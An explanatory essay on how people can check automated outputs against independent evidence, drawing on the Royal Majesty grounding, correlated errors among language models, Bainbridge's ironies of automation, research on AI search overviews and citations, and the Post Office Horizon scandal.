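# Preserving Users' Independent Means of Checking Automated Outputs Against Reality

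## What it takes to check a system's output

People rely on software for much of what they know about the world, such as a ship's position, an account balance, or the meaning of a foreign letter, and they now ask AI models questions of almost any kind. Each output should match some fact in the world, which researchers call the ground truth. Checking an output, often called verification in the research literature, means comparing it with evidence to decide whether it is right. People who cannot check may still do well, because most of a good system's outputs are correct, but they cannot tell which ones are wrong. A shipping accident in 1995, before AI models came into common use, showed what checking requires.

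### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. About 34 hours later, with 1,509 people on board, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

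The autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna had separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading, without allowing for the wind and sea that were pushing it west-southwest. The coordinates on the receiver's screen kept the same size and format. The only warnings were one second of wristwatch-like chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on the screen. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the flag.

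The crew had other evidence. A second receiver used Loran-C, which navigates by radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 meters of water under the keel, but that night it was set to 0, as it would be in harbor. At 3 meters, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the ship struck. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer only acknowledged the reports and took no action.

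Several of the apparent checks on the bridge did not test the GPS against anything independent. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS. An alarm would sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed data, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal. The master asked the second officer whether he had seen a particular buoy, which was a sensible question because a buoy does not depend on satellites. The officer had not seen it, but he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so he said yes.

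The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) object to such explanations, which they think amount to saying that the crew should have tried harder. They distinguish data that were available from data that were easy to observe. The GPS receiver stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, and its warning letters were about a sixth the size of the coordinates. Two rows of latitude and longitude are hard to compare without plotting both. The crew probably also thought they had cross-checked, because the chief officer had seen a radar echo when and where he expected the first buoy. The echo almost certainly came from a different buoy.

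Much of this fits the NTSB's findings about design, but it works less well for the second buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the buoy meant a position to the second officer, so reporting the buoy meant reporting that the ship had passed that position. He may well have thought this way, but his report gave the master the GPS reading a second time, when the master had asked for something else.

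### Evidence, skill and an occasion to look

A checker first needs independent evidence, meaning evidence about the facts that would not be wrong for the same reason as the output. Someone who asks a chatbot how long a shop accepts returns can find such evidence in the shop's own terms of sale. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure provides little independent evidence, because its second answer could be wrong for the same reason as its first.

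Evidence is useful only to someone who can interpret it. Suppose a tenant has an AI model translate a landlord's letter. The original letter is the best possible evidence of what the landlord wrote, but a tenant who does not know the language cannot use it to check the translation. The officers of the Royal Majesty could read charts and buoys well, but they did not know enough about how the instruments were connected. They had learned the bridge system on the job, without formal classes or a test, and the NTSB thought they probably did not know what the position alarm could not detect.

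A checker also needs time, motive and authority. An insurance clerk whose software recommends rejecting a claim may have the file open and know how to read it, but with two minutes per claim, there is no time to do so. If supervisors want reasons only when the clerk departs from the recommendation, the clerk has little motive to check. If only a manager can overturn the recommendation, finding a mistake may change nothing. On the Royal Majesty, the officers mostly lacked motive. Under company rules, officers were to call the master when an expected mark did not appear, so authority was not the problem. But the ship's GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary.

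A user who lacks any one of these cannot check the output, and someone else often decides whether they exist. A ship on the same route today could not consult Loran-C. The U.S. Coast Guard shut down its Loran-C signals on February 8, 2010, after officials had certified that ships did not need the system for navigation and that GPS did not need it as a backup. The Coast Guard acted for the ordinary reasons that few people still used Loran-C and it cost public money, and a spare source of evidence looks like waste while the main system works.

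### Degrees of independence

How independent a check is depends on the fault. The position alarm usually sounded when buildings or the ship's own superstructure blocked the satellites for a few minutes and made the GPS position jump about. But it was useless against a steady drift under dead reckoning. Loran-C would have caught that drift because it relied on different transmitters. A lookout could check by sight, without relying on any transmitter.

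Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a system errs in 5 of every 100 answers and a checker catches 90 percent of the errors. That leaves 0.5 errors per 100 answers. Now suppose that in 80 percent of the errors, 4 out of the 5, the checker relies on the same faulty source as the system and misses them all. The checker still catches 90 percent of the one remaining error, which leaves 0.1, so 4.1 errors get through. In general, with *e* errors per 100 answers, a shared fraction *s* and a detection rate *d* on the errors that are not shared:

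errors left = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

| Share of errors with a common source | Errors left per 100 answers | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 72% |
| 50% | 2.75 | 45% |
| 80% | 4.1 | 18% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 0% |

When the shared fraction is 80 percent, a more careful checker hardly helps. Raising *d* from 90 to 100 percent only reduces the errors from 4.1 to 4.0, while keeping *d* at 90 percent and halving the shared fraction reduces them to 2.3.

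The commonest everyday case is asking a second AI model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Two models can fail on the same false claim by coincidence or because of something they have in common. If one fails on 10 percent of false claims and the other on 5 percent, both fail together on 0.5 percent if their errors are independent, and on 5 percent if the first also fails on every claim the second does.

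Tests have found a large overlap in language models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

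In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the panel's votes overall, but nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

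Checking a model's output with a model from another company may add only a little protection. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of true and false claims. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. More accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they made more similar mistakes. A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them is then wrong and the user has a reason to look further. It can also help by finding a document that the user then reads. Designers can build in independence from the start. Some voting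 systems, for example, are software-independent, meaning that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

### Explanations are not evidence

AI models will usually explain an answer on request. But the explanation comes from the same system as the answer, so whatever made the answer wrong can make the explanation wrong too. A model that gets a tax rule wrong can still explain clearly why the rule applies. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's radar screen showed a detailed map with the ship right on its track, because the map took the ship's position from the GPS, which was wrong.

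An explanation can still lead users to evidence, such as a section of the tax code that they can read for themselves. Users can also check some explanations, such as a sum or a short proof, by working through the steps.

A user can also check whether a system contradicts itself, using only the system. Gorbett and colleagues gave their models opposite claims separately, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a user can see this without knowing the right answer. The method fails when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. Models trained to be consistent make nearly all their errors this way, so their consistency offers little reassurance.

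### Bainbridge's argument

Users can misjudge an output in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting or needlessly rechecking a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems the aid does not flag.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself helps to produce these failings. If so, they are not all the user's fault, and more care or more automation may not cure them. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

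Both tasks depend on abilities that automation weakens. Manual skill declines without use. So does knowledge of the process, because people gain it by acting and seeing the results, and they easily recall only what they use often. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore be a novice again when the system fails, which is also when the job is hardest, because something has already gone wrong. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

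Monitoring a system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In 1995, the officers of the Royal Majesty copied GPS coordinates onto a chart every hour without noticing the letters on the GPS display that marked the coordinates as estimates.

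Checking is also difficult when a computer is used because it does the job better than people can. The operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Rechecking everything does not solve this problem. In one study that Bainbridge mentions, performance got worse with a computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

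Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of plant operators and pilots and reported no new experiment. Some of the argument applies to AI answers better than the rest. Much of the difficulty in those settings came from time pressure, and Bainbridge granted that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A person reading a chatbot's answer about a lease can usually take an hour over it. Some answers are also far easier to check than to produce. For example, a person needs no skill at planning journeys to look up whether a suggested train exists.

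The point about knowledge still applies, because it does not depend on time pressure. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on skills their supervisors had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have them. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

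## How AI answers displace their sources

Before AI answers, people who looked something up online usually found the evidence along with the answer. A search for how long cooked rice keeps returned a list of pages, and the reader often had to open one to learn anything. Google had long placed short extracts above some of its results, but an AI answer goes further by merging several pages into new text. The reader gets the answer at once, so opening a page becomes an extra step, mainly for checking.

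Much of the research concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google introduced in 2024 and usually places above its search results. According to industry figures in Meng Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), they appeared on 43 percent of US searches by mid-2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Britain's Food Standards Agency recommends eating it within a day, while the US Department of Agriculture allows three or four days for leftovers. Both assume the rice was cooled quickly.

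An AI search system usually starts by turning the question into web searches and retrieving pages, most of which the user never sees. A chatbot sometimes skips this step and answers from what its model learned in training, so the user has no source page to open. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and 8.8 percent of the responses had no citations.

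Next, the system selects the pages it will write from. In a list of results, the British and American advice might appear two lines apart. If the system selects only one of them, the disagreement is lost before any writing starts. The sources Google uses are often not the ones in the list below, although Google describes them as "top web results". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8 percent of the domains in the overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The sources also vary with the language of the question. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the sites in Google's overviews for Chinese and English queries and found that only about one in thirty of all the sites appeared in both sets.

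The model then writes new text from the selected pages and can leave out dates, context and disagreements. One overview in Xu and colleagues' data gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Another called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 directing debut, although one of its two sources dated the film to 2023. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which Google's AI results attributed a higher risk of infection and haemorrhage to women who had had an abortion, when the study in question had found the higher risk in women who decided against one.

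The system also attaches citations, but a link shows only that the system has associated a page with a sentence. The reader still has to check whether the page supports the sentence, and often has to find the relevant passage first. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) describes the selection of sources, the writing and the display of citations as "black-box platform decisions", so outsiders can only infer from the results how they work.

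Finally, the interface determines how many sources the user sees. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight sources. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025 a desktop screen highlighted at most three, and a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". Some answers displayed no references. Aral and colleagues found references in 92 percent of Google's AI answers overall, but in only half of those about Covid.

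### How often people open the sources

Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 US adults, recorded in March 2025. When a search page had an AI Overview, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it had none. They clicked on a source in the overview in only 1 percent of visits. They stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

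These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so they may have misclassified some pages. They also counted clicks on only the first three sources. Searches that produce an overview differ from those that don't, since questions and longer queries are more likely to trigger one. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits, but Pew's data cannot show that overviews caused it.

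Agarwal and Sen (2026) addressed this problem with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January and February 2026, just over a thousand Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every overview and moved the results up to fill the gap. More than 95 percent of people noticed no change or were unsure. The table gives the average number of clicks on outside websites per search.

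| Searches | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Showing an overview therefore led to about one fewer website visit for every four searches. The share of searches with no such visit rose from 54 to 72 percent. The overview's position seems to matter a great deal, but Google chose each position, so searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen revised the overall reduction in clicks from 38 to 39.8 percent and reported that links inside the overviews drew only about 8 percent of all clicks. According to Meng Liu, a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues (2026), also found a reduction of about 40 percent.

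These experiments measure how often people open a source, not how often they use it to check an answer. Most people in the group without overviews were probably clicking just to get an answer. But someone who opens a page for that reason also sees its date, its author and the sentences around the answer, and may notice a problem without looking for one.

Chatbots send people to websites even less often. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 percent of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4 percent of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6 percent for Google. The comparison is rough because a session can contain many questions and because people also use ChatGPT for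 tasks that don't involve opening a website, such as drafting an email.

Some evidence points the other way. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* gives figures from the marketing firm Semrush for search terms that produce AI Overviews. The share of those searches that ended without a click fell from more than 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent in October. People may have been learning to use the links, but Google was also adding overviews to new kinds of searches during that time, which could have lowered the share even if nobody's habits changed.

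### Sources that people would not have found

Click counts can make AI answers look worse than they are. A person who leaves a search page without clicking may have given up or may have found what they needed. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes, for example, gains little from opening a second page. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that neither a click nor its absence has a fixed meaning.

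A stronger defence is that AI answers lead people to sources they would never have found. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the best evidence for this, an experiment at The Washington Post in October and November 2024. A random group of the 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site got an AI answer above the usual results, with links to as many as five articles. The share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on the articles in the answer offset 14 of those points. Readers who got the answer opened fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so each opened about 6 percent more articles overall. Those articles also leaned towards less popular topics.

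This result favours AI answers, and it shows that a drop in clicks on ordinary results can hide a rise elsewhere. But it may not carry over to the open web. Every source in the experiment was a Washington Post article, so readers couldn't discover other publishers, and the extra searches kept them on a site where the next article was one click away. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, each reader's topics were no more varied than before. The added variety for individual readers came from the text of the AI answers.

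On the open web, overviews offer some unfamiliar sources. Xu and colleagues found that many of the domains in overviews are missing from the first page of results. This makes Google's selection harder to understand, but it also lets a curious reader reach sites that the first page would not have listed. In their data, the five most common sites made up 20 percent of the links in overviews and 47 percent of the links on the first page. Aral and colleagues, who collected 2.8 million search results in 2024 and 2025, found that AI answers linked less often to little-visited sites. The two studies used different queries and defined variety differently, so both may be right. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT sends a larger share of its visitors to reference, academic and technical sites than Google does. These benefits are limited because people rarely click. If Pew's figure is still roughly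 right, about one visit in a hundred leads to a source in the overview, and the less familiar sites can get only some of those clicks.

### Whether the citations support the answers

An early audit found that citations in AI answers were often unsound, which gives people a reason to open the sources. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four systems, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits them with introducing two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A ten-sentence answer whose only citation supports its sentence would have perfect precision but poor recall. Across the four systems, recall averaged 51.5 percent and precision 74.5 percent.

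Two years later, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, which ran the project with the BBC, published the results as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to AIB's summary, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. The results were somewhat better than the BBC's own from earlier that year, and all four companies have since replaced or updated the models. An accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit lists sourcing failures, including invented links, sources that are hard to reach and incorrect attribution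 of syndicated stories.

The largest recent measurement is Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews from the spring of 2026. They had a language model split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. The pages clearly supported 84.6 percent of the claims and loosely supported another 4.4 percent. The other 11 percent were unsupported. The pages contradicted 2.7 percent of the claims, conflicted with each other on 1.4 percent, and did not address 7 percent. In one contradicted claim, an overview said the Artemis II mission orbited the Moon, but the source described a loop around it without entering orbit.

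The two studies counted different things, so this result may not be as much better than the broadcasters' 45 percent as it looks. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, of which about 1.4 were unsupported. If one bad claim makes a whole answer fail, even a modest error rate per claim can make a large share of answers fail. The broadcasters also asked only about news and judged answers on more than whether they agreed with a source.

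The 11 percent could be too high or too low. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98, so the comparison seems reliable. However, the researchers could not read everything behind paywalls and left out social media pages, so they may have missed support for some claims. The figure could also be too low because they counted the 10:30 p.m. finish for the 2026 Oscars as loosely supported, even though the time came from the previous year. They also checked claims against the cited pages, not the ground truth, so a false claim counts as supported if the cited page makes the same mistake.

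Better sources do not seem to solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the sources and the accuracy of the summary. They rated the domains in overviews as more credible on average than those on the first page of results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources in AI answers than in ordinary results. Aral and colleagues used older data and sorted sites into broad categories, while Xu and colleagues used continuous scores that were available for only 60 percent of the links in overviews. Google may have improved its selection of sources between the two studies, but they are too different to establish that.

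### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can affect a reader who never follows it. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot questions of their choice and rate how much they trusted each answer (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). The answers had zero, one or five citations, assigned at random. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links from earlier participants' questions that were unrelated to the answer.

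People trusted answers more when they included citations, even if the links were random, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent), even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. Those who checked trusted the answer less. Checking may have exposed bad links, or doubtful people may have been more likely to check, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

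The study was small and measured what people reported, not whether they acted on a wrong answer. But Aral and colleagues cite a larger experiment with a similar result, in which links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Trust rose most among people with less education. So a link makes an answer easier to check but also makes people feel less need to check it. Because even a useless link has the second effect, companies have some reason to show citations whether or not they are accurate. Citations are only part of why people who could check answers so often don't.

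### What happens to the sources

Many of the websites that publish the evidence people use for checking depend on visits from search engines. The experiments establish that overviews reduce those visits per search. The size of the overall loss in traffic is less certain. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, has written that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported. Digital Content Next, a trade body for large publishers, found from 19 members' data that traffic from Google was lower than a year earlier. Xu and colleagues give the median decline as 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025. They also cite an estimate that overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia by about 15 percent, and the case of The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90 percent of its visitors.

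Year-on-year comparisons mix the effect of overviews with everything else that changed, including the move to chatbots. Shi and colleagues found that 20 to 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, their use of ordinary search engines had fallen by about 39 percent, although households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from the rest. However, Meng Liu cites a study in which AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities they can link to.

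Aral and colleagues predict that these losses will give publishers less reason to pay for original reporting and research. This is plausible, but the traffic studies count visits and don't measure whether publishers now produce less.

Publishers could also respond by pulling their pages out of AI answers. Cohen and Davies (2026), cited by Meng Liu, expected publishers' reliance on visitors from search engines to keep them from opting out. Until 2026, a website could keep its content out of AI Overviews only by harming its ordinary search listings. After an order from the UK's competition regulator, Google added a setting without that effect and opened it to all websites on August 31, 2026. Meng Liu studied about 22,000 sites that already blocked at least one AI crawler, a program that collects web pages for AI companies, because these sites seemed most likely to opt out. Google does not publish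 which sites use the setting, so Meng Liu checked whether overviews still cited them. After a week, overviews still cited more than 99.5 percent of the blocking sites with enough data. By mid-November, the share of sites without citations had not risen.

Few sites have left so far, perhaps because a site that leaves alone probably gives up its place to a competitor. But eleven weeks is a short time, and publishers might still withdraw together or use the setting as a threat in negotiations over payment.

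Many sites refuse to supply training data, which they can do without becoming less visible in search. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as news sites that publish misinformation, according to research that Meng Liu cites. This could leave AI companies with worse training data, but it does not by itself take evidence away from users, who can still open the pages in a browser.

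Blocking web archives makes it harder for anyone to establish what a page used to contain. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, and a user may need one if a page has changed since an AI system drew on it. In August 2025, Reddit told The Verge that it would let the archive save little more than Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive's copies. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that The New York Times was blocking the archive's crawlers and that The Guardian had restricted its access, also out of concern about AI companies taking their work.

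AI systems also cite pages that contain AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 26,266 web addresses from the answers of four AI systems and could extract text from 19,154 of them. A commercial detector classified about 16 percent of those pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

The researchers first tested the detector for errors. It correctly identified all 200 human texts in one sample, but it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. The 16 percent figure is therefore more likely too low than too high. If the detector missed AI text in the cited pages at the same rate, the true share would be about 23 percent.

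AI-written pages may not be independent evidence, though they are not necessarily wrong and some have been carefully edited by people. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so if a chatbot's answer about cooked rice agrees with a page that another model wrote, both may contain the same error. The page usually carries no label, so a reader who opens it to check the answer may not realize that it offers little protection against error. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which AI systems draw on such pages and produce more of them. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often AI systems cite AI-written text, but they did not test whether the answers that cite it contain more errors.

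## Disputes where only the system's owner holds the records

Unlike someone who doubts an AI answer about cooked rice, someone who disputes a debt or a breath-test reading may have no other source to check, because the organization making the claim also holds the records behind it. The British Post Office and Australia's welfare department both pursued large numbers of people for money they did not owe, and in each case it took years of complaints and a court case to establish that the debts were wrong.

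### The Horizon accounts

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999, the Post Office gave them an accounting and sales system called Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. According to *Conduct of the Bates Litigation* (2021), the Post Office depended on Horizon for an accurate record of every branch transaction.

At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals. If they were lower than the amounts in Horizon's own records, the screen showed a shortfall. The subpostmaster could make up the difference or agree to settle it later, and the Post Office treated that agreement as a debt. The screen had no option for disputing the figure, so a subpostmaster who disagreed had to call a helpline. The branch could not start the next trading period until the subpostmaster had closed the accounts.

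Subpostmasters could count the cash in their branches, but a shortfall was measured against Horizon's figure for how much there should have been. They could also print reports of recent transactions. In the case that 555 of them eventually brought, experts for both sides agreed that these reports revealed some causes of shortfalls. Other causes were difficult or impossible to find from a branch because they lay in parts of the system that subpostmasters could not see.

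Fujitsu had better records in its audit store, which kept a full copy of the transactions. Only the Post Office could request extracts, and Fujitsu charged for requests above a yearly quota. The Post Office did not routinely consult the store before holding a subpostmaster responsible. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted handing over in the litigation.

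The judge describes many of these errors in Fraser (2019), *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No 6) "Horizon Issues"*. In one, from 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon ended up recording the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be missing £24,000 that it had never received. She could see that something had gone wrong, but only Fujitsu could establish what. The same fault had affected dozens of other branches since 2010.

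In Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge found that Fujitsu's staff could also remotely insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that in the early version of Horizon an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had denied for years that remote changes were possible. Nobody can now establish how often they happened, because for much of the system's life the access logs did not record what staff had changed.

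Complaints usually ended up with the system's owner. Pamela Stubbs, a subpostmaster who reported repeated shortfalls, never saw the outcome of any investigation, although her MP had been promised a full one. In *Post Office Group Litigation*, a judgment published among the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's documents, the court found that the investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". Fujitsu had every record it needed to investigate, but Stubbs could not tell whether it had done so.

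The Post Office could bring criminal prosecutions itself, and it used Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Some subpostmasters had accepted false balances so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office charged them with false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to avoid a theft charge. Seema Misra fought her case, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010, a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers had received a report of a bug in the newer version of Horizon, but they did not tell the defence.

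About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions and that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

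Sir Wyn Williams, the chairman of the public inquiry, concluded that Post Office bosses should have realized the system was faulty but went on maintaining that it was accurate. The first volume of the inquiry's report, summarized in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), covers compensation and the harm to the victims. Later volumes will cover the prosecutions and who knew what and when. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, those volumes will appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and even that is unlikely.

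### The presumption that the computer was working

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The rule began with mechanical instruments, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, and it saves courts from hearing evidence about every clock and speedometer. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the necessary evidence.

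Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. They also had to show that there was no reason to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It argued that the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Computer Weekly revealed that the Post Office had written to the Commission in 1995 to support the change. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the year Horizon's rollout began.

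Horizon is a strong counterexample to the Commission's view of computer errors. A false shortfall looked exactly like one caused by theft or a miscount, so nobody could tell from the total that it was a computer error.

It is harder to say how much the repeal contributed to the convictions. The journalist Nick Wallis, who has long covered the scandal, writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, as far as he knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The presumption could still have shaped what lawyers thought worth arguing. Even with section 69 in force, Misra might still have been convicted. The Post Office would have needed a statement that Horizon was working properly. Fujitsu, whose engineer testified against her, would probably have supplied one, but a statement from the system's owner is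 useful only if someone else can test it.

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she offered a narrower version, which would have ended the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

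The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the prosecution relies on some kind of computer evidence in about 90 percent of criminal cases, most of it as uncontroversial as CCTV footage or hospital notes (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). Without the presumption, she argued, defence lawyers would make the prosecution prove that every device worked. In a rape case that depended on social media messages, this could require a statement from a foreign company that British police have no power to compel. She warned that some cases might collapse, harming the victims.

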